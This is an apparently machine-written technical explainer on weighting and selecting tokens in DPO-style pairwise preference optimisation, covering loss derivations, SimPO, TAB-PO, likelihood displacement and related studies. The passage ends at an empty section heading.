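# Weighting and selecting individual tokens in pairwise preference optimisation

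## What is pairwise preference optimisation, and where do tokens enter its loss?

Pairwise preference optimisation is a family of methods that train a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The best-known method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which appeared in 2023. Developers usually apply it after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to follow instructions from example answers.

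A language model writes in tokens, each a word or part of one, and a response may contain several hundred. The label on a preference pair applies to each whole response and doesn't show which tokens made the difference. DPO's loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, contains one term per token, all with equal weight. Since 2024, researchers have proposed many losses that weight tokens unequally, or that keep some tokens and drop the rest (token selection). They aim to improve credit assignment, which means working out which tokens made one response preferable to the other. Many also aim to reduce collateral change, meaning changes in the model's behaviour that are unrelated to the preference, such as lost skills, repetition or longer answers.

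### How a preference becomes a loss

Language models are autoregressive. Given a prompt $x$, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a complete response $y$ is therefore a product over its tokens, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

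Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the response, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens.

Preference pairs can come from human annotators, though much recent work uses other models as graders. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one of its models on about 61,000 pairs built from GPT-4's grades. GPT-4 had scored four responses to each prompt; the best became the chosen response, and a random one of the other three became the rejected response. Chosen responses averaged 269 tokens and rejected ones 235, so each binary label covered about 500 tokens on average.

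Learning from such labels requires some assumption about how they arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

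where $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Maximising an estimated reward alone tends to go wrong, because the estimate is reliable only on text that resembles its training examples. The standard remedy is to add a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy (the model in training, $\pi_\theta$) has moved from the reference model (a frozen copy of the starting model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$). The divergence is the average of $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over responses that the policy writes. The objective is the expected reward minus this divergence multiplied by a coefficient β.

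The older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, fits a separate reward model to the preference pairs and then optimises the penalised objective by reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip both steps. They started from a known result, that the best policy under the penalised objective has the form

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x, y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

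where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this for the reward gives $r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the policy in the place of $\pi^*$ and taking the negative log-likelihood of the recorded preference gives the DPO loss for one pair:

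$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big( \beta\, \big[ \rho(y^+) - \rho(y^-) \big] \Big)$$

Here $\rho(y)$ stands for the log-ratio of a whole response, $\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$.

Training minimises the average of this loss over the dataset. The expression inside σ, called the margin, is zero at the start because the policy and the reference model are identical, so the loss starts at log 2, or about 0.693. The loss depends only on the margin, which can grow even while the chosen response becomes less probable, provided that the rejected response's probability falls faster. This is called likelihood displacement.

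The constant β sets the strength of the KL penalty in the original objective. In the loss, it multiplies the difference between the two responses' log-ratios to give the margin. With β = 0.1, a margin of 2 requires the log-ratios to differ by 20; with β = 0.002, they must differ by 1,000. A small β therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference model before the loss becomes small. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026) report in *GAW-PO* that practitioners commonly use about 0.1. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model with DPO at seven values of β between 0.2 and 0.002. The average score on eleven benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering peaked near β = 0.02. Below that it fell steeply, and at 0.002 the model had lost almost all its ability.

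### The loss written as a sum over tokens

The logarithm of a product is a sum, so each response's log-ratio splits exactly into one part per token:

$$\rho(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \rho_t, \qquad \rho_t = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)}$$

where $c_t$ is the token's context: the prompt and everything before the token in the response.

$\rho_t$ is the token log-ratio. A value of 0.2 means that the policy gives the token a probability about 22% higher than the reference model does in the same context, and a value of −0.4 means a probability about a third lower. Multiplying $\rho_t$ by β gives the implicit token reward, which is the token's contribution to the response's reward.

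The split needs no new assumption, but reading each part as a reward for its token does. *From r to Q** (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) offers a justification for this reading by treating each token as an action the model takes given the prompt and the text so far. Its derivation arrives at the same loss, with the sums over tokens written out.

Once the sums are visible, it is easy to put a number in front of each term. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, wrote down this general form, which contains DPO as the case where every token weight $w_t$ equals 1:

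$$\mathcal{L}_w = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta \left( \sum_{t=1}^{|y^+|} w_t^+ \rho_t^+ - \sum_{t=1}^{|y^-|} w_t^- \rho_t^- \right)$$

Token selection is the special case in which every weight is 0 or 1. If the weights count as constants during the update, the gradient of this loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_w = -\beta\, \sigma(-m) \left[ \sum_t w_t^+ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^+ \mid x, y_{<t}^+) - \sum_t w_t^- \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t^- \mid x, y_{<t}^-) \right]$$

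The reference model affects the margin but contributes no gradient, because it is frozen. The gradient therefore pushes each token's log-probability with strength β × $w_t$ × σ(−m), up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one. Here σ(−m) is the probability of the wrong ordering of the pair under the policy's current implicit rewards. It is one half at the start of training, and approaches 1 on pairs that the policy ranks badly wrong and 0 on pairs that it has learned. Rafailov and colleagues reported that the model can degenerate without this factor.

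The same factor, σ(−m), scales the gradient from every token in both responses, so changing one token's weight changes the margin m and therefore the gradient from every other token. This effect is usually small. Each unit of weight changes σ(−m) by at most β/4 times the size of that token's log-ratio, which is 0.01 for β = 0.1 and a log-ratio of 0.4. At the first step the effect is exactly zero because all the log-ratios are zero.

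Suppose that β = 0.1, the chosen response has three tokens with log-ratios 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, and the rejected response has four with log-ratios 0.3, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.4. If every token has a weight of 1, the chosen sum is 0.8 and the rejected sum is 0, so the margin is 0.08. If the last rejected token keeps its weight of 1 and the other three rejected tokens drop to 0, the rejected sum becomes −0.4 and the margin rises to 0.12. A variant of this scheme raises the last token's weight to 4, so that the total weight of the rejected response stays the same as with equal weights.

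| Weights on the four rejected tokens | Margin | Loss | Push on each chosen token | Push on the last rejected token | Push on each other rejected token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 (DPO) | 0.08 | 0.654 | 0.048 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.12 | 0.635 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 4 | 0.24 | 0.580 | 0.044 | 0.176 | 0 |

Dropping three tokens barely changes the push on the one that remains, but the total push on the rejected response falls from 0.192 to 0.047. Quadrupling that token's weight restores most of the total and concentrates it on one token. The loss also falls from row to row, even though the model is the same in all three, so a lower loss under one weighting is not evidence that it trains better than another.

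Even with equal weights, some tokens change the model more than others. Dutulescu and colleagues point out that the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's output scores has a total size of 2(1 − p), where p is the token's current probability. This size is 0.02 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 1 for a token with a probability of 0.5. Low-probability tokens therefore already dominate the update.

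### SimPO: averaging over length and dropping the reference model

One widely used variant changes the weight of whole responses while still treating the tokens within each response alike. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced DPO's reward with the average log-probability of the response's tokens and added a constant γ, the lead that the chosen response must reach:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \frac{\beta}{|y^+|} \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y^-|} \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x) - \gamma \right)$$

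This loss uses no reference model. That saves computation, but the main reason was a mismatch between DPO's reward and generation. The reward compares the model's probabilities with a reference model's, while generation uses only the model's own, so a response can earn a high DPO reward and still be one the model is unlikely to write. Meng and colleagues found that in almost half of the training pairs that a DPO model ranked correctly by reward, the rejected response had the higher average log-probability. The loss averages log-probabilities over tokens to correct for length. A sum gets lower with every extra token, so when the chosen response is longer, a loss based on the sum can favour it only by inflating the probabilities of long sequences.

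Li and colleagues classify SimPO as a case of the weighted loss in which every token has the weight 1/|y|. The match is loose, because SimPO weights log-probabilities and the general loss weights log-ratios. But the 1/|y| weight explains why the two methods use such different values of β. SimPO works well with β between 2.0 and 2.5, which is only 0.007 to 0.008 per token in a 300-token response.

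SimPO has no KL penalty. Meng and colleagues relied on a small learning rate and varied data to keep the policy near its starting point. They saw no collapse with proper tuning, but conceded that the model could in principle reach a low loss and still degenerate.

### Three chat benchmarks

Much of the evidence on token weighting comes from three benchmarks in which a strong language model acts as the judge. As originally set up, they measure the following:

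- AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate: how often GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, prefers the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's own on 805 instructions.
- AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate: an estimate of that same win rate if both answers had been equally long.
- Arena-Hard: how often the judge prefers the model's answer to that of an early GPT-4 on 500 technical problems, with no correction for length.
- MT-Bench: the average mark from 1 to 10 that the judge gives to answers on 80 questions in eight categories.

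The length correction matters a good deal for preference-trained models. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the same GPT-4 model to be either concise or detailed. Its raw win rate was 22.9% with the concise prompt and 64.3% with the detailed one, while its length-controlled win rate rose only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

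*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports 98.6% agreement between Arena-Hard's rankings and Chatbot Arena's. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that strong model judges agree with people over 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agree with one another. MT-Bench is nonetheless the weakest of the three benchmarks for comparing training methods. Meng and colleagues found that different methods scored about the same on it and suspected that the small differences were noise.

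How SimPO compares with DPO depends on the test. In 2024, SimPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 44.7% on the instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, against 40.3% for DPO. Removing length averaging lowered SimPO's rate on a Mistral model from 21.5% to 11.9% and made the output long and repetitive. When Huang and colleagues repeated the Llama comparison in 2026 with a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, SimPO again had the higher length-controlled win rate, 56.8% to 49.0%, but it scored below DPO on MT-Bench. SimPO's chat advantage did not carry over to the newer Olmo 3 model and the eleven mostly technical benchmarks, where Dutulescu and colleagues measured averages of 40.6 for SimPO and 41.0 for DPO.

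Scores are also of little use for comparison across different sets of experiments. The same Llama 3 model, before any preference training, scored 22.3% on Arena-Hard in the SimPO experiments and 37.6% in those of Huang and colleagues, most likely because the two used different judges.

### What a token-weighting method has to decide

Methods in this field get their token weights from sources such as a contrast between two models, a separate reward model, the policy's own internal signals, a comparison of the two responses, or a fixed rule based on position. Huang and colleagues, for instance, ask the starting model which response is better and take the weights from the attention between its one-token answer and each token in the responses. Dutulescu and colleagues compare gradients to check whether making a rejected token less likely would also make the chosen responses less likely.

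The attention weights apply to both responses, while the gradient weights apply only to the rejected one and leave every chosen token with a weight of 1. Weighting only the rejected response fits the aim of not penalising harmless text, but it doesn't identify which parts of the chosen response deserve reinforcement.

Weights can also stay fixed or change with the policy. Both of these methods compute them once, before training. This takes little compute, but the weights are then based on a model that the policy gradually moves away from during training. Weights that depend on the current policy avoid that problem but must be recomputed at each step. Using them also requires deciding whether the gradient should pass through the weights. If it does, the formula above gains an extra term, and the model can lower its loss by shifting the weights.

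The last decision is what the token weights in one response should add up to. In DPO, this total equals the number of tokens in the response. Huang and colleagues scale their weights to keep the same total, while Li and colleagues set the total for both responses to the length of the shorter one. Dutulescu and colleagues use weights no greater than 1, so their total can be less than the number of tokens.

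The total of the token weights can matter as much as their distribution. When Huang and colleagues kept the same relative weights but made them add up to 1 in every response, they raised β from 0.005 to 2.0 to compensate. The length-controlled win rate rose slightly, from 60.8% to 62.0%, but the Arena-Hard score dropped from 52.1% to 44.6%. A method that changes both the distribution and the total therefore needs a control that spreads the same total evenly across tokens. Without one, its gains may come from weighting the whole response more or less heavily.

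## What happens when every token counts equally?

DPO weights every token equally, but its implicit reward varies from token to token, and training learns these rewards only from labels on whole responses. If the largest rewards and penalties fall on the right tokens, DPO already performs credit assignment and doesn't need extra weights. *From r to Q**, by Rafailov and colleagues, supports this view with a derivation and an example.

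### The token reward that DPO learns

The derivation supposes that each token earns some true reward $r(c_t, y_t)$, where $c_t$ is again the prompt and the text so far, and that the Bradley-Terry model applies to the totals. $V(c_t)$ is the reward that the best policy can still expect to collect from that point on, net of the KL penalty. It is zero once the response has ended. The best policy $\pi^*$ then satisfies

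$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)} = r(c_t, y_t) + V(c_{t+1}) - V(c_t)$$

The implicit token reward is therefore the token's own reward plus the change the token makes to the response's prospects, as measured by V. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the advantage. A word that commits the model to a false statement is penalised at once, before the statement is complete. When the implicit rewards are summed over a response, the V terms cancel except for V at the prompt, which is the same for both responses and drops out of the comparison. This leaves the DPO loss, with a coefficient of 1 on every token.

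Rafailov and colleagues also proved that every token reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model has an equivalent of this form. DPO therefore does not rule out any pattern of credit in advance. How close the learned pattern comes to the true one depends on the training data.

Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, the writer asks whether to negotiate a job offer. The correct summary mentions an offer of 38k for an entry-level position. They changed this to an offer of 250k for a management position and coloured each token by its implicit reward. The wrong salary and position stood out, while the other tokens kept about the same values. The model had learned to distinguish these errors from comparisons of whole summaries. But the evidence is a handful of examples judged by eye, and Rafailov and colleagues asked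 for a larger study.

They also searched for the most probable summary under the DPO model, which under their theory is equivalent to searching for the highest reward. Keeping five candidates at a time raised the win rate by 10–15% over ordinary generation. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. This pattern is typical of a search that exploits errors in a learned reward, but the experiment tests whole sequences and provides little evidence about the credit given to single tokens.

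### Why preferences cannot fix the reward of each token

Suppose the correct summary is "offered 38k", the wrong one is "offered 250k", and each has two tokens. One reward gives 1 to "38k" and 0 to the other tokens. Another gives 1 to "offered", 0 to "38k" and −1 to "250k". Under both, the correct summary totals 1 and the wrong one totals 0, so both predict that annotators will prefer the correct summary 73% of the time. Comparisons between complete responses can't show which reward is right, however many are collected.

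This freedom is known as potential-based shaping. Two token rewards $r$ and $r'$ are equivalent if some function Φ of the text so far satisfies

$$r'(c_t, y_t) = r(c_t, y_t) + \Phi(c_{t+1}) - \Phi(c_t)$$

with Φ equal to zero at the end of a response. The Φ terms cancel over a response just as the V terms did. In the example, Φ is 1 after "offered" and 0 elsewhere.

Equivalent rewards also lead to the same best policy. If the reference model always begins with "offered" and then gives "38k" and "250k" equal probability, the best policy at β = 1 raises the probability of "38k" to 73%. The implicit rewards are then 0 for "offered", 0.38 for "38k" and −0.62 for "250k", whichever of the two rewards we start from. DPO therefore yields one particular allocation, in which a token gets credit when it changes the expected outcome.

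Deriving weights from some other token reward means picking one of many possible allocations, and the preference labels can't justify that choice. Unequal weights also stop the V terms from cancelling, so the derivation above doesn't support a weighted loss, which needs a separate justification.

### The shared prefix

Two responses to the same prompt may open with the same words. Each token in this shared prefix occurs twice in the loss, once per response, and both times in the same context. Its combined contribution to the gradient is

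$$-\beta\, \sigma(-m)\, (w_t^+ - w_t^-)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)$$

When all tokens have equal weight, a token that appears in both responses after the same prefix receives zero net gradient, because the chosen response raises its log-probability exactly as much as the rejected response lowers it. The token's log-ratio also cancels out of the margin.

When a token in the shared prefix has different weights in the two responses, its net weight is the chosen weight minus the rejected weight. For example, weights of 1.2 and 0.9 leave a net weight of 0.3, which pushes up the probability of a token that cannot have caused the preference. SimPO has the same side effect because it weights each token by 1/|y|, so it pushes the prefix's probability down whenever the chosen response is longer. GAW-PO lowers weights only in the rejected response, so it can only push the prefix's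 probability up.

In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out a drawback of this cancellation. If the model gives a correct token in the shared prefix a low probability, DPO does not directly raise it. The probability can still change, because updates for later tokens alter the same parameters.

Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, subtracted the rejected response's gradient from the chosen response's at the start of training. They used 1,000 preference pairs and five models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Across the models, 90.9% to 94.8% of the entries in the combined gradient were near zero, compared with 3.9% to 19.7% for supervised fine-tuning, which uses only the chosen response.

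Sasaki and Sato attribute the difference to tokens the two responses share, particularly at the beginning. They counted parameters, however, so their figures don't show that 90% of tokens cancel. The paper gives no threshold for "near zero", and its DPO gradient includes the factor β while the supervised gradient doesn't. With a fixed threshold and a β below 1, some of the gap could come from scale alone. Sasaki and Sato concede that the effect may weaken or vanish when the responses have no tokens in common.

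The same experiments give some support to using DPO without token weights. On two GPT-2 models, the update learned from one preference dataset interfered with another dataset 11 to 35 times less under DPO than under supervised fine-tuning. Merging two separately trained models also lowered performance on the helpfulness task less with DPO (by 0.027) than with supervised fine-tuning (by 0.110). However, these comparisons don't show whether a weighted loss would do better than plain DPO.

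### After the responses diverge

Once the responses differ, identical words no longer cancel exactly, because they follow different text. From then on, DPO pushes up the probability of every token in the chosen response and pushes down the probability of every token in the rejected one, whether or not the token affected the preference. Fodeh and colleagues call this gradient dilution.

Fodeh and colleagues study a task that shows the problem clearly. The model reads a text and returns the information it contains as JSON, a data format in which brackets, quotation marks and field names surround the content. A wrong answer may differ from the right one in a single label. Only some tokens are decisive, meaning that replacing them would make the answer right or wrong. Decisive tokens make up 20.0% of the output on PV-Miner, a dataset of messages between patients and clinicians, and 13.4% on SciERC,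 a dataset of scientific text. Fodeh and colleagues split the gradient after the first difference into a sum over decisive tokens and a sum over the rest, and note that most of the terms come from the rest.

Counting terms overstates the dilution, because a token the model predicts with near certainty, such as a routine bracket, adds little to the gradient. But when Fodeh and colleagues tracked the gradient during training, formatting tokens still accounted for a visible share of it under DPO and its variants.

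Their other complaint is that DPO protects no individual token. If an update changes the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens by $\delta_t^+$ and those of the rejected tokens by $\delta_t^-$, the margin changes by

$$\Delta m = \beta \left( \sum_t \delta_t^+ - \sum_t \delta_t^- \right)$$

Suppose the log-probability of the correct label falls by 0.5, that of the other chosen tokens rises by 0.2 in total, and that of the rejected tokens falls by 1.0 in total. The bracket is then 0.7, so the loss goes down even though the correct label has lost 39% of its probability. Fodeh and colleagues call this preferred-token erosion. It matters most for rare labels, which the model is often already unsure about.

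TAB-PO keeps the DPO loss with its equal weights and adds a supervised term, called a barrier, for the chosen tokens that the model finds unlikely:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TAB-PO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\, \frac{\sum_t g_t \left[ -\log \pi_\theta(y_t^+ \mid c_t) \right]}{\max\left(1, \sum_t g_t\right)}$$

The gate $g_t$ is 1 if the token's current probability is below a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise. The standard settings are τ = 0.87 and λ = 0.5. With ten tokens below the threshold, each gets an extra upward push of 0.05. This push does not fade as the model learns to rank the pair, and stops only when the token's probability reaches 0.87. It also applies to tokens in the shared prefix.

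Fodeh and colleagues trained six models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The chosen responses were correct answers, and the rejected ones were near-copies with realistic errors, such as a label that the model often confused with the right one. The scores are F1, which combines the share of returned items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found, on a scale up to 100. TAB-PO raised F1 over supervised fine-tuning by an average of 3.84 points on PV-Miner and 5.77 on SciERC. It beat the best of six other preference methods in 39 of 42 comparisons. On SciERC, the largest gains came in labelling relations between terms and in coreference, which means finding different mentions of the same thing:

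| Model | Measure | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | TAB-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Relations | 22.5 | 25.2 | 38.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Coreference | 9.7 | 12.1 | 24.8 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Relations | 53.3 | 54.5 | 58.7 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | Coreference | 49.6 | 50.6 | 60.8 |

These gains are large, but they may not come from selecting the right tokens. The barrier is additional supervised training on correct answers, and none of the six other methods applies an ordinary supervised term to every chosen token throughout training. The closest is DPOP, which penalises the model only when the probability of the whole chosen response falls below its starting value.

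The threshold tests support the same conclusion. On a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, raising τ from 0.87 to 0.95, so that the barrier covered more tokens, changed the PV-Miner scores by less than half a point. Lowering it to 0.25 cut them by 18.3 points on average. The score for detailed labels fell to 48.6, below the 70.7 that DPO reached with no barrier. Erosion alone doesn't explain why a narrow barrier should be worse than none.

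Fodeh and colleagues also tried giving decisive tokens larger weights in addition to using the barrier. This added 0.1 to 1.5 points, depending on the measure, which was little compared with the barrier's contribution.

### Likelihood displacement

Erosion can lower the probability of the whole chosen response, which is a case of likelihood displacement. In one run, Sasaki and Sato trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. The average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247 after the first epoch to −308 after the last. The average for the rejected responses fell further, from −259 to −437, and the margin between the two grew throughout.

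Part of the decline may follow from where DPO starts. Rafailov and colleagues use the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}} \left[ \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big( \pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta \big)$$

The right-hand side is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model, so responses typical of the reference model must lose probability on average. Developers often create the reference model by supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, which makes those responses typical of it. When Rafailov and colleagues skipped this step, the average implicit reward showed little trend and the chosen responses' rewards stayed above zero.

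Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, found displacement in a much simpler setting, including in models without supervised fine-tuning. They trained on one prompt at a time, each asking whether the model agreed with a statement, with one-token responses. When they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten prompts, and "Yes" became more likely. In Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, training the model to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but this was harmless because other spellings of "yes" became more likely.

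The explanation starts from how a model scores tokens. The model turns the context into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h$, and scores each token $z$ by the inner product of $h$ with that token's vector $W_z$. For one-token responses, the difference in log-probability between $y^+$ and $y^-$ is $(W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}) \cdot h$, so training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$. Whatever the two vectors have in common cancels, and every token whose vector points in the remaining direction gets a higher score.

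A toy case with one number per token shows how the opposite answer can gain. Let the vectors be 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves $h$ in the direction −1 − (−1.5) = 0.5. In units of the step size, the score of "Yes" rises by 0.5, while the scores of "No" and "Never" fall by 0.5 and 0.75. The loss falls because "No" gains on "Never", even though "Yes" gains on both.

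For longer responses, the hidden states at every position play a part. Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity from them, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

$H^+$ and $H^-$ are the sums of the hidden states over the chosen and the rejected response. A higher score means the responses are more similar, which should cause more displacement. To test this, a preference dataset was divided by score, and models were trained on groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's score, the more the probability of its chosen responses fell, without exception. Edit distance, which counts how many changes turn one text into the other, did not predict the falls. Displacement therefore depends on how similar the model's hidden states are for the two responses, and pairs that differ in only a few words are not always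 the ones at risk.

In their main experiment, they used DPO to train two instruction-tuned models to refuse unsafe prompts, most of which the models already refused. Each model wrote two responses per prompt, and a judge model marked refusals as preferable. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, and a reward model picked the better one. Training lowered the refusal rate instead of raising it, from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma with 2 billion. Rates on unseen prompts fell by similar amounts.

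Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised term on the chosen responses also prevented it, but raised the refusal rate less. The danger of displacement seems to depend on the data. DPO often improves general instruction following, so Razin and colleagues infer that displacement may often be harmless in that setting.

In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) later derived a rule for how a single training step changes a response's probability. The rule treats responses as unrelated and predicts that a response gains probability if it wins more often in the data than the model's current rewards imply. At the start of training, those rewards imply a 50% chance of winning, so a response that always wins should gain. When the data contained one pair,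 the chosen response did gain probability, as did a response with a similar meaning. With many pairs, however, a single step lowered the probability of many chosen responses. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to similarities in meaning between responses, which let an update for one pair affect others. Razin and colleagues saw the chosen response's probability fall even with one pair, but over a whole training run rather than a single step.

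### Noisy credit, interference and length

Arguments for token weighting often combine complaints that have different causes. One complaint is noisy credit, which means that DPO pushes the probabilities of tokens that had nothing to do with the preference up or down. A word such as "the" appears in both chosen and rejected responses, so the upward and downward pushes on it tend to cancel over many pairs, unless the word is more common on one side. More data should therefore reduce this noise, but weights that pick out the decisive tokens could reduce it with fewer pairs.

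Interference means that an update meant for one token or response changes the probability of others that the model represents similarly. It occurs even with one-token responses, where it is clear which token deserves the credit. Adding more pairs can make it worse, and better credit assignment may not help either. If two similar responses differ in one word and the weights single out that word, training comes close to the case of "No" and "Never". Using pairs whose responses differ more, or adding a supervised term on the chosen tokens, addresses the problem more directly. GAW-PO's weights on rejected tokens are also meant to reduce interference.

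In DPO, a longer response has more total weight because every token adds to it, decisive or not. The effect of length can also be mistaken for interference. Razin and colleagues found that pairs with high CHES scores often had a longer rejected response. For Llama 3, over 99% of the inner products between the hidden states of different responses were positive, so extra rejected tokens nearly always raised the score.

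Corrections for length adjust the total weight. SimPO does this by averaging, and LD-DPO by reducing the weight of the longer response's extra tokens. Fodeh and colleagues tested averaging on PV-Miner, where outputs ranged from 35 to 1,140 tokens, and the score for locating the right passage rose from 85.3 to 86.4. On SciERC the equivalent score also rose, but the coreference score fell from 35.1 to 34.8. Using pairs of equal length would remove the imbalance but leave noisy credit and interference in place.

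## What justifies giving each token its own weight?

DPO is derived from an objective whose KL penalty has the same strength β at every position. The usual justification for token weights is to let that strength vary by position and repeat the derivation. In its common form, this gives a loss with unequal weights, plus extra terms that weighted losses ignore. Researchers also disagree about whether important tokens should face a stricter or a looser penalty. A few methods use a different justification, such as TIS-DPO, which treats its weights as an importance-sampling correction.

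### A penalty that varies by position

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, set out the derivation in a short form. They give each position its own penalty strength $\beta_t$ and look for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi} \left[ \sum_t \left( r(c_t, y_t) - \beta_t \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)} \right) \right]$$

They then solve each position by itself. In a given context $c_t$, the part of the objective that concerns the next token equals

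$$-\beta_t\, \mathrm{KL}\big( \pi(\cdot \mid c_t) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid c_t) \big) + \beta_t \log Z_t$$

$$\pi^*(y_t \mid c_t) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t) \exp\!\Big( \frac{r(c_t, y_t)}{\beta_t} \Big)$$

where $Z_t$ makes the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so $\pi^*$ is the best choice. Solving for the reward gives

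$$r(c_t, y_t) = \beta_t \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)} + \beta_t \log Z_t$$

The last step adds up these rewards over each response, puts the policy in the place of $\pi^*$, and inserts the totals into the Bradley-Terry model. The margin becomes

$$m = \sum_t \beta_t^+ \rho_t^+ - \sum_t \beta_t^- \rho_t^- + \left( \sum_t \beta_t^+ \log Z_t^+ - \sum_t \beta_t^- \log Z_t^- \right)$$

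Without the bracket, this is the margin of the weighted loss, with token weights $w_t = \beta_t / \beta$.

### Do important tokens get a stricter or a looser penalty?

Since $w_t = \beta_t / \beta$, a larger weight means a stricter penalty. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it may seem odd to restrict the most important tokens, but argue that these tokens dominate the reward and are therefore the most exposed to over-optimisation.

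Zhao and colleagues instead want important tokens to be free to move further from the reference model. They define a token's credit as $c_t = \beta / \beta_t$ (a number here, not the context) and multiply the log-ratios by it. The derivation calls for the inverse, $\beta_t / \beta$. A token with half the usual penalty should have a weight of 0.5, but their loss gives it a weight of 2, which is the correct weight for a token with twice the usual penalty.

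Both groups describe a real effect of a large weight. With a fixed reward, the best log-ratio is inversely proportional to $\beta_t$, so a token with twice the weight moves about half as far. But training starts without a fixed reward. The gradient on a token is proportional to its weight, so if tokens could move independently, one with twice the weight would at first move twice as far, and its contribution to the margin, $\beta w_t \rho_t$, would be four times as large.

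The stricter penalty would appear only with enough data to determine the total rewards and enough training to fit them. Developers often make just one pass through a preference dataset, so the early behaviour is probably the better guide. In that case, a large weight mainly causes the model to attribute more of the preference to that token, and labels on whole responses can't confirm that attribution.

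### The normalising terms

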